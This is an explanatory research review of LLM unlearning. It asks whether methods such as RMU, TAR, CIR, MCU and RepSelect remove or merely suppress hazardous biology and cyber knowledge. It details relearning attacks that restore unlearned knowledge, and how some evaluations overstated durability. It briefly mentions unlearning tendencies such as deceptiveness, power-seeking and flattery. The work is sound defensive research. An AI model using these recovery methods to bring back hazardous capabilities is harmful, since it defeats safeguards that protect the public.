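SSPU's low cyber score doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the model, because a test score measures only the answers a model gives. Unlearning can lower the score by removing knowledge from the weights, or by suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights but stops the model from using it. Someone who has the weights may be able to reverse suppression.

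Examining a model's activations isn't enough to tell whether unlearning removed knowledge from its weights. Researchers sometimes do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict answers from the activations. Probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, yet further training brings most of the answers back, so the knowledge was still in the weights in a form the probes couldn't detect.

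Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that the model had learned that year. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

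I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date in the Middle Ages, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, because that would require retraining the model many times with different answers. Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity by trying to recover the answers.

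### How the test works

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that share little information, so that learning some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
5. Score it on V.

The retraining data contain none of the answers in V and don't help the model guess them. If the model answers V well after retraining, those answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on T can bring them back because unlearning acted on both groups in the same way. RMU, for instance, uses the same random vector for all forget texts, so training that undoes its effect on one group is likely to undo it on the other.

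Many relearning tests retrain the model on the same material they later score, so some of the recovered accuracy could be new learning. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), retrained an RMU model on a small part of the biology forget set and found 48.4% accuracy on the forgotten material, compared with 64.6% before unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new unlearning method, which doesn't use projection, also became less effective when the model was retrained on the forgotten TOFU biographies. Deeb and Roger point out that these tests usually lack a baseline, since nobody knows how fast a model that never had the knowledge would have learned it. They used two independent groups of facts, so they could retrain for longer without teaching the model the answers it would be scored on.

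### The 2024 results

Deeb and Roger used four datasets. They divided each into five parts, retrained on four and scored the fifth.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Academic questions, with different subjects in T and V | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cyber questions from WMDP | Original training |
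| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Extra training before the test |

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and "random incorrect answer", which trains the model on false versions of each fact. They applied each method to facts written as plain sentences but retrained and scored the model on multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact whatever form it comes in. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

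The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the three datasets of facts from original training. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60%, for example, random guessing would score 25% and so have a recovery rate of 42%. An unlearned model that scores 52.8% would have a recovery rate of 88%, but only 79% of the original's accuracy above chance. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge had survived.

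On the Years dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the dates RMU was meant to remove. The need to protect retained knowledge therefore does not explain the failure. A developer could accept all the damage that projection is meant to prevent and still only suppress the facts. In a 2024 essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger called the tested methods "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

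On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best score on V was 31.2%, so the two methods may have removed nearly everything the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that extra training changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns the facts just before unlearning them.

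They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. The test therefore detected hidden knowledge even when only some people's birthdays were hidden, although this artificial setup may not resemble what unlearning does in practice.

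Researchers were still using the test in May 2026, when *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with the Years dataset and a version of WMDP-Deduped that Sondej and Yang had filtered further in 2025. RMU lowered cyber accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss. Biology accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and rose to 49.8% after retraining, recovering about 62% of the loss. The smaller recovery in biology is weak evidence of removal, because RMU had also cut the biology model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, and this general damage may have limited the recovery.

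### Guessable questions

The test works only if learning T does not help the model answer V. Suppose that a fifth of the questions in V repeat facts from T, and that unlearning has removed everything. After retraining, the model answers the repeated questions correctly and guesses the rest, for a score of 40%. If the original model scores 60%, the recovery rate is 67%, although the weights held none of the answers before retraining.

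The original WMDP has this problem because it contains near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill. Deeb and Roger filtered out both kinds and kept 785 of 3,260 biology and cyber questions as WMDP-Deduped. They filtered aggressively, and most of the questions they dropped probably would not have compromised the test. Removing skill questions also narrows what the test can measure. The ability to write code is hard to divide into independent facts, so a good result on WMDP-Deduped is weak evidence about practical hacking skill.

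Small flaws in the data can reverse a result. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared twice with different years of birth, and retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays for all three methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

Random Birthdays also shows how far retraining alone can raise a score. The model that scored 31.2%, about six points above chance, could not have known any of the answers. Part of the gap is probably noise, since Deeb and Roger kept the best of many attempts and each score had a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. They had no such control for WMDP-Deduped. Such a control would require a comparable model that had never seen the hazardous material.

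### Attackers with other data or more computing power

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, but a low rate doesn't prove that it was removed. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Undoing the change for T might then not restore the facts in V, but someone with more computing power or a better technique might still find the answers.

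The test also doesn't measure protection against someone who already has the hazardous texts. However complete the removal was, that person can teach the model the missing facts or give it the documents to read. Roger acknowledges this in the essay, and also that removal can't withhold dual-use knowledge from criminals alone. If a developer wants a model to help students with hacking exercises, it has to keep the knowledge that criminals would use.

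One reader of the essay objected that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole shaped like the missing facts, and a little related training could then restore them. Roger replied that an attacker could also use such a hole to recover the facts. I(U(θ), Y) would not be zero either, because the shape of the hole would depend on the facts, so the objection describes another form of suppression.

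### How the choice of test changes the result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defences whose developers had presented them as resistant to further training. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. TAR unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated attempts to restore it. Neither uses projection, but the problems Qi and colleagues found could affect any relearning test.

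Qi and colleagues repeated three of the retraining attacks from the TAR paper on biology knowledge, running each five times with the developers' own code and different random seeds. The TAR paper had reported no recovery for two of the attacks and partial recovery, to about 45%, for the third. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The published numbers were within the range of the new runs, so the original results were real but happened to favour the defence. Small changes to the training configuration, or a switch to a widely used training program, made recovery more reliable. Even before retraining, an early version of TAR scored above 45% instead of about 25% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and judged its full written answers.

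An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the best recovery across attacks is more informative than the average. Deeb and Roger therefore reported the best result from a range of attempts, while the TAR paper's main table gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on one dataset. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the undefended model.

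A defence can also appear durable because retraining breaks the model. Qi and colleagues found that some of TAR's apparent resistance came from instability in the first steps of retraining, which probably damaged the model. When the researchers avoided this instability, most of the biology accuracy returned. Ataee and Triantafillou found a related effect in a relearning test of unlearned Llama-3.1-8B models. The RMU model regained an average of 27 percentage points of accuracy across biology and cyber, while models whose general abilities had already collapsed regained little. A low score after relearning, like a low score straight after unlearning, therefore needs to be read alongside a general test such as MMLU.

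Qi and colleagues restored much of the TAR model's accuracy on the hazardous questions without using hazardous data. They trained it only on its own retain set, the biology texts it was supposed to remember. A laboratory that adapted such a model to ordinary biology could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Deeb and Roger's test gives the attacker facts of the same kind as the hidden ones, which may be more than an attacker needs.

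Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which attacks a defence should withstand, and they compare this to the ratings for safes. One rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

### Which projection methods have relearning results

Few papers on projection include a relearning test.

| Method | What its developers tested it on | Published relearning results |
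|---|---|---|
| COP | TOFU, RWKU | None |
| OrthoGrad | Image classifiers, speech recognition | None in the main paper |
| GU | TOFU, MUSE, WMDP-Cyber | None |
| UUE | TOFU, WMDP | None |
| NSRU | TOFU, WMDP | None |
| SSPU | WMDP-Cyber and general tests | None |
| UNO | Image generators | Retraining on some of the forgotten images |
| CIR and MCU | WMDP-Deduped, Years | The Deeb and Roger test |

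Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) and Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) use projection to avoid the dominant components. Less cyber knowledge could be recovered when they were combined with RMU than when RMU was used alone. UNO was compared with a model trained from scratch, which is the baseline Deeb and Roger found missing elsewhere.

There is some indirect evidence on how thoroughly GU removes knowledge. Zhou and colleagues got their best result on hazardous knowledge by adding GU to gradient difference, one of the methods that had only suppressed facts from original training in the Deeb and Roger test. Projection only withholds part of the update, so there is no obvious reason to expect more thorough removal. A relearning test is hardly necessary for UUE, as published in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, because deleting its adapters restores the original model.

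Much of the evidence for COP, GU and UUE comes from TOFU. A relearning test on those models would be informative if it recovered the biographies. If it did not, the Random Birthdays results suggest that the same unlearning method might still fail on virology learned during original training.

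## Collapse of Irrelevant Representations and Minor Component Unlearning

GU and UUE start from the knowledge to keep, whereas the method in Sondej and Yang's (2025) *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* starts from the forget set. CIR identifies what the forget texts have in common, removes it, and unlearns with what is left. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduced Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which applies the same idea to the loss. Both papers use the relearning test of Deeb and Roger.

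### Unlearning one capital damages another

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by erasing the fact, but also by weakening the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to follow "is" with an answer. The last two changes would also make the model worse at other sentences built the same way.

Sondej and Yang computed the weight update that would unlearn the French fact and compared it with the updates for other facts. Its cosine with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 0.84, which they describe as unlearning Spain's capital 84% as strongly. This is a prediction, since they did not carry out the unlearning. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) explain in *RepSelect* that it comes from one gradient computation per fact in the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The cosine predicts the damage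 only for a very small step, and only if the two gradients have about the same length.

| Compared fact | Overlap with the French update |
|---|---|
| Spain's capital, in English | 84% |
| France's capital, in German | 54% |
| France's capital, in Spanish | 48% |
| France's capital, in Russian | 16% |
| France's capital, in Portuguese | 4% |
| Two capitals from fiction | 37% and 19% |
| Which elements common substances contain | 7–10% |

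The overlap depends more on wording than on meaning. To first order, unlearning the fact about France in English affects the model's knowledge of Spain's capital about twenty times as strongly as it affects the same fact about France in Portuguese. A method such as OrthoGrad could protect the fact about Spain by projecting its gradient out of the gradient for the fact about France, but because the two gradients have a cosine of 0.84, this would lose 71% of the first-order progress.

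Sondej and Yang think the same thing happens with hazardous biology. On their account, most of an unlearning update damages general concepts that the hazardous facts share with harmless biology, so the model can no longer produce the facts even though they stay in its weights. Other biology texts use the same concepts, so retraining on those texts repairs the concepts and the facts come back. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could restore one group of facts by training on another.

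### The 0.1% threshold

If this account is right, forgetting should last only when it leaves the shared concepts intact. Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs on cyber knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. They split each run at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting before that point survived relearning, while forgetting after it was usually reversible, though some of it partly lasted. They suggest this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed losses of up to 5%, found high recovery rates.

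All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one subject, so the threshold may not carry over to other methods. Later results support the general tendency but not a sharp limit. Very low disruption was neither sufficient nor necessary for lasting forgetting. In one run from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, CIR lowered cyber accuracy to 23.6% while raising the loss on Wikipedia text by only 0.01%, but relearning brought accuracy back to 38.9%. In another run, RMU combined with CIR and MCU raised the Wikipedia loss by 10% while unlearning the dates of historical events, and relearning lifted accuracy only from 31.7% to 33.7%, far below the original 68.4%.

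### Filtering activations rather than weights

Methods that limit disruption often compare the unlearning update with a retaining update, weight by weight, and block updates to the weights where the two conflict. Sondej and Yang tested this on part of one weight matrix, again with the capital of France. They counted an update to a weight as useful if it also lowered the probability of the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris", and as disruptive if it damaged the Spanish fact. They used a third fact, the capital of Italy, to predict which updates would be disruptive.

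Blocking individual weights gave a ratio of disruption to useful transfer of 33%, and blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix cut it to 5%. This is because the gradient is an error vector times the layer's input, so an input entry that many sentences share causes damage down an entire column, and a shared entry of the error vector causes damage along an entire row. The Italian and Spanish facts damaged much the same rows and columns, though not exactly the same weights.

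Blocking a column amounts to setting one entry of the input activation to zero, so this is filtering in activation space. The comparison covers one fact and part of one matrix. Both versions also blocked entries instead of projecting, so the result does not directly show how CIR would compare with a gradient projection such as GU.

### How CIR builds an update

Setting whole entries to zero is crude, because a model spreads each concept over many entries and each entry takes part in many concepts. CIR therefore projects out directions. With x for the layer input and δ for the error vector of one word or word piece, the procedure runs as follows:

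1. Run the forget texts through the model and record x and δ at each feed-forward layer being trained.
2. Compute the mean of the recorded inputs and their dominant components. Do the same for the error vectors.
3. Remove from each x its parts along the mean and the first 24 components, and from each δ its parts along the mean and the first 36.
4. Multiply the two remainders to form the update, and rescale it to a fixed length.
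5. Recompute the components after each pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

The exact numbers matter little, since anything from 12 to 48 components worked about equally well.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the French fact produces the input (4, 1, 0) and the error vector (3, 1, 0), and the Spanish fact produces (4, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The first entry stands for what the two sentences share. The cosine between the two updates is the product of the cosines of their inputs and of their error vectors, 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.85. CIR removes the first entry from all four vectors. The French fact's input and error vector both become (0, 1, 0), and the resulting update no longer changes the layer's response to the Spanish input. The update is also a thirteenth as long as the original. The rescaling in step 4, which Sondej and Yang use to stabilize training,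 makes up for the lost length.

CIR assumes that whatever many forget texts have in common is irrelevant to the hazard. This is reasonable for separate facts, since each fact appears in only a few sentences, while words such as "virus" appear in many. CIR does not check which directions the retain set uses, so unlike UUE, it does not bound how much unlearning affects retained knowledge. But it also does not depend, as UUE does, on the retain set covering the right directions.

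Sondej and Yang also changed the forget loss. They began with Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that lowers the cosine between a model's current and original activations on forget texts until it reaches zero. Training can lower the cosine by adding a large arbitrary vector while leaving the original activation intact. For example, adding (0, 10) to an original activation of (1, 0) lowers the cosine to about 0.1. Their replacement, MLP Breaking, instead lowers the dot product, which would still be 1 in this example. It also acts on the outputs of the feed-forward layers, before the model adds them to the stream of activations that passes between layers.

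In a search over settings on cyber questions, without any training on retained texts, accuracy after relearning was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% when MLP Breaking replaced the Circuit Breakers loss. Adding the CIR projection lowered accuracy more than changing the loss did.

### The "80 times" and "30 times" claims

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, with 144 biology and 203 cyber questions from WMDP. Sondej and Yang set aside a fifth of the questions to develop the method and reported results on the remaining 112 biology and 165 cyber questions. For each question, a language model wrote three short sentences stating the tested fact, and these sentences formed the forget set. The retain set came from web pages on biology or on computer science.

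Sondej and Yang compared CIR with gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, stopping each run when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by a set amount. The limit for CIR was 0.1%. Neither of the other methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under that limit, so they raised it to 3% for those two methods, allowing thirty times as much disruption.

The CIR paper reports that CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cyber, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. The disruption figure is the ratio of the two stopping limits, which the researchers chose. The accuracy figures are ratios between reductions, and the baseline's reduction was close to zero. No method could usefully lower biology accuracy by more than about 39 points, from the original 64% to the 25% expected from guessing. An 80-fold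 advantage therefore means that Circuit Breakers, the best baseline on biology, left post-relearning accuracy at most half a point below the original.

Dividing by the baseline's small reduction makes the result unstable. The abstract in the NeurIPS listing for *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* gives 30 times for biology and 6 times for cyber, with the same model and baseline. A change of less than one point in the baseline's reduction could turn 80 into 30. The multiples show that the baselines' forgetting hardly survived relearning, but the accuracy that remains after relearning is a much better measure of what CIR achieved.

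Training on retained texts also contributed to that accuracy. Without it, accuracy after relearning was 51% on biology and 41% on cyber, so on biology the projection alone left most of the knowledge recoverable. Allowing CIR ten times more disruption, up to 1%, brought little further improvement. The model became less and less likely to write out the hazardous answers, but relearning undid most of the extra forgetting.

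### Why dominant components recover fastest

Sondej and Yang inferred from relearning results that relearning repairs shared representations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured the repair directly. It found the dominant components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement relearning reversed.

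A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Along the many minor components, activations moved less and returned less. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, and even for runs that used CIR. CIR filters the vectors that form each update, but this evidently does not stop activations from moving along the dominant components.

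Dominant directions account for most of the change partly because their activations are larger, even if unlearning doesn't target them. If unlearning halved an activation of (10, 1), the first entry would move by 5 and the second by 0.5. The difference in recovery is more informative because recovery is measured as the share of each movement that relearning reversed.

The paper's theory derives both halves. Let σₖ² be the variance of the activations along component k. Then the average squared movement along that component during unlearning is roughly proportional to σₖ², and after T steps of relearning

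share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose relearning has continued long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 3%, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

Even if an attacker can carry out those steps, training on related facts may never restore the minor-component values that the hidden facts depend on. Dominant components reflect features that many texts on a subject share, so the training signals from different texts add up. Along minor components, each text has its own pattern, so the signals largely cancel.

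The derivation assumes that the network's activations change linearly with its parameters, and that training can move the activations equally easily in every direction. It also assumes that the attacker's data have the same dominant components as the forget set. This last assumption probably holds in the Deeb and Roger test, where both groups of facts come from one subject. The theory thus explains why relearning might favour dominant components, but it does not guarantee that a real model will resist relearning.

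### How MCU redirects forgetting

MCU removes the mean direction and the first few dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. It finds these directions once, from the original model's activations on the forget set.

Suppose the original output is (10, 1), where the first direction is dominant. The dot product of this output with itself is 101, and the first entry contributes 100 of that. MLP Breaking can therefore make nearly all its progress by shrinking the shared first entry. With MCU, the loss depends only on the second entry, so changing the first no longer lowers it. A weight update can still change the first entry as a side effect, because MCU changes only the loss. CIR filters the update itself, so a developer can use the two together.

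The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP questions that Sondej and Yang had selected. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on biology, 57.6% on cyber and 65.1% on MMLU. Each arrow points from accuracy after unlearning to accuracy after relearning.

| Method | Biology, % | MMLU, biology run | Cyber, % | MMLU, cyber run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 |
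| RMU + MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 46.5 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 → 47.6 | 63.7 | 28.0 → 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 → 39.5 | 63.5 | 31.7 → 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 |

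When MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU were combined, relearning restored biology accuracy to only 26.4%, barely above guessing, and cyber accuracy to 31.6%. The model kept about 4% of its original above-chance accuracy on biology and about 20% on cyber. MMLU fell by less than one point. No other projection method with published results on hazardous knowledge has shown comparable resistance to relearning. The experiments also independently replicate CIR's main result.

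CIR produced most of the improvement, but only with the right loss. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered biology accuracy after relearning from 58.8% to 29.7%. Adding it to RMU lowered that accuracy only from 49.8% to 47.6%, though it prevented nearly all of RMU's damage to MMLU performance. MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by 0.7 to 3.8 points and was useful only when combined with CIR. This is a weak result for a method derived directly from the theory. It may be because updates still disturb the dominant components without CIR's filter.

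Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an alternative to MCU, looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it reduced cyber accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for MCU, with slightly higher MMLU. MCU did better on biology, with 26.4% compared with 31.4% for SAM.

The paper often compares methods by how much accuracy rises during relearning. This favours MCU on cyber, because the model with MCU started at 25.9% and the model with CIR alone started at 20.2%. A fairer comparison uses versions of the two models with almost equal accuracy before relearning. In that comparison, cyber accuracy after relearning was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it, and biology accuracy was 25.4% with MCU and 29.6% without it, so MCU's benefit does not come from a difference in starting accuracy.

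The small number of questions is a bigger reason for caution. The test covers a fifth of the facts, about 29 questions in biology and 41 in cyber. Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, so a single biology question could account for MCU's 3.3-point advantage on biology. Results on two other models make chance a less likely explanation. On Gemma2-9B, adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 33.3% to 28.1% on biology and from 30.3% to 24.3% on cyber. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 26.1% on biology and from 41.7% to 36.4% on cyber.

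### Which directions matter

The MCU experiments tested whether the choice of directions matters by removing three sets of equal size from the loss: the dominant components, the components ranked just below them, and random directions. All runs used MLP Breaking with CIR.

| Directions removed from the loss | Biology after relearning, % | Cyber after relearning, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 37.2 |
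| Random | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Next in rank | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| Dominant (MCU) | 26.4 | 31.6 |

Only removing the dominant components made a difference. However, the other sets were weak controls because they matched MCU in the number of directions but not in how much of the activations they removed. The cyber runs removed 32 of 4,096 directions, and 32 random directions contain on average less than 1% of an activation's squared length, so removing them does almost nothing. The comparison therefore supports MCU's choice of directions over an arbitrary one, but it cannot show whether MCU works because relearning easily repairs those directions or because MCU removes so much from the loss.

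MCU's results on biology also depend on how many directions it removes and whether it treats the mean as a separate direction. Removing only two directions left accuracy after relearning at 36.7%, worse than without MCU, while removing between four and 32 left it between 24.2% and 26.4%. Accuracy was 35.4% when the procedure did not treat the mean separately.

Sondej and colleagues examined which directions in the weights an attacker's training changes. Within the components they analysed in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 most dominant accounted for 34% of the attacker's change to the weights. The same 50 accounted for between 33% and 41% of the changes made by four earlier unlearning methods, but only about 6% of those made by RepSelect, the group's successor to CIR. This fits the idea that fragile unlearning and relearning act on the same directions.

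Their measurements fit less well with the claim that minor components are specific to the forget set. Activations varied about four times as much on forget texts as on retained texts along the most dominant directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the least dominant directions analyzed. By that measure, the dominant directions separate the two kinds of text better. However, retained texts vary much more along the dominant directions than along the minor ones, so editing the dominant directions does more damage. Avoiding them can therefore limit disruption even if the minor components are not specific to the forget set.

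### Facts, skills and tendencies

The CIR and MCU experiments used only 347 of the WMDP questions. Sondej and Yang started from WMDP-Deduped, which leaves out questions that test a skill. To separate the hazardous answer cleanly from harmless context, they kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. They also dropped "all of the above" and "none of the above", and removed questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance, since there was no knowledge to remove. The remaining questions test short, separate facts, which suit a method designed to find what is specific to each text. They don't cover longer explanations or practical skills.

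A skill such as writing attack code appears in many texts and forms, so CIR would probably treat much of it as common and leave it intact. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested skill removal with other methods. They tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl while keeping Python and Bash, and ran the programs it wrote to check whether they worked. With RMU on all layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps in one run, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs, Bash performance fell too far before Perl performance had fallen enough. RMU on a single layer caused less damage, but training on a handful of examples then restored at least half of the lost ability. Nobody has published a comparable test of CIR or MCU.

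Scale is another open problem. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Their forget set was also close to ideal, because it stated every tested fact in plain sentences with little harmless text around it. Most text in existing forget sets is benign. Writing better ones would take experts much work and produce a list of dangerous facts that nobody could safely publish.

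Sondej and Yang noticed that the answers to some WMDP cyber questions are easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 scored questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven questions. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model getting better at using the test's format to guess, which would make CIR look less durable than it is.

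Multiple-choice accuracy after retraining on similar facts is also only one kind of evidence. Proud and Fram made large RMU edits that weakened two Qwen3 models' ability to rank the correct answers to geography questions. When asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer instead, the models still identified the correct one for every fact tested. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* leaves adversarial prompts and reduced numerical precision to future work, but it includes a second relearning attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. With MCU and CIR, accuracy after this attack was only 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cyber. The test is a useful diagnostic, but an attacker who had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one.

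Few independent researchers have tested either method. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) ran relearning attacks on several well-known unlearning methods and found that all of them failed once the attacker had tried enough training settings. It did not test CIR because no model unlearned with CIR was publicly available.

Sondej and Yang expected tendencies, such as deceptiveness or power-seeking, to be harder to remove than facts. A tendency can appear across many texts, so the harmful part may be a dominant component, which CIR would protect. RepSelect addressed this in 2026 with two main changes. It weakens the dominant directions of the weight gradient instead of deleting them, and it first trains a temporary adapter on the forget set so that the model displays the behaviour to be removed.

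Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on facts and on two tendencies, flattering users and giving abusive answers about animals. They measured the average probability the model gave to each word or word piece of a reference answer. On biology facts, RepSelect lowered this probability for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.160 to 0.017, and relearning raised it only to 0.033. On abusive answers about animals, RepSelect lowered it from 0.156 to 0.128, but relearning raised it to 0.178, above its starting value. Training the original model on abusive answers also raises the probability, so RepSelect still helped, but the result was only about 13% lower than the original model's after such training.

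Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per word piece compounds to a thousandfold reduction over an answer of 50 word pieces. That applies to one particular answer, but a model can be abusive in many other words. In follow-up experiments, RepSelect protected better against both tendencies returning when it used stronger damping and took the dominant directions from the retain set instead of the forget set. The paper now recommends this version. On biology and cyber facts, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point.

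## BLUR and the overlap of hazardous and legitimate knowledge

Botulinum toxin can be used as a biological weapon, and doctors inject it, under the name Botox, to treat migraines. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) ask how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should respond to a question about Botox and migraines. The question is about ordinary medicine, so the model should keep the knowledge needed to answer it, but a forget set on weapons would cover botulinum toxin. Much of biology and computer security is dual-use in this way.

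Projection can handle such a field only if three conditions hold. First, hazardous knowledge must have directions that legitimate knowledge hardly uses. Otherwise the projected update shrinks towards zero, as in the two-parameter example, or vanishes, as UUE's can. Second, the retain set must cover the knowledge worth keeping, at least for methods that take their protected directions from it. Third, deleting the facts in the forget set must remove the dangerous capability.

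### Directions shared by harmful and useful training

The most direct measurements of overlap concern a model's behaviour rather than its hazardous knowledge. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined whether safety training changes a model's weights in directions that other training does not. For each of five open Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then used a singular value decomposition of the difference to find the leading alignment directions.

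They then trained the aligned models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the alignment directions. For comparison, they kept the part in random subspaces of the same size. Another model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows results for subspaces with half the possible number of directions.

| Part of the update kept | Maths, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Harm, Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Maths, Llama 2 7B | Harm, Llama 2 7B |
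|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Leading alignment directions | 55% | 1.92 | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random choice of alignment directions | 53% | 1.78 | 25% | 2.09 |
| Random subspace | 53% | 1.74 | 25% | 2.15 |
| All of it | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

The leading alignment directions strengthened both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions have large effects on behaviour in general, whether good or bad. But on Llama 2 7B, the choice of directions mattered more for harm than for mathematics, which suggests some specificity to harm. The alignment directions carried about 52% of the harmful update's effect, against 21% to 25% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were about 60% and 50%.

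Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but damaged mathematical ability less.

They also measured overlap directly. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span two subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions. The overlap is

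‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

This is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For two single directions it is the squared cosine, which was the share of progress lost in the two-parameter example. Two random subspaces also overlap a little. If each has 100 dimensions in a space of 1,000, the expected value is 0.1.

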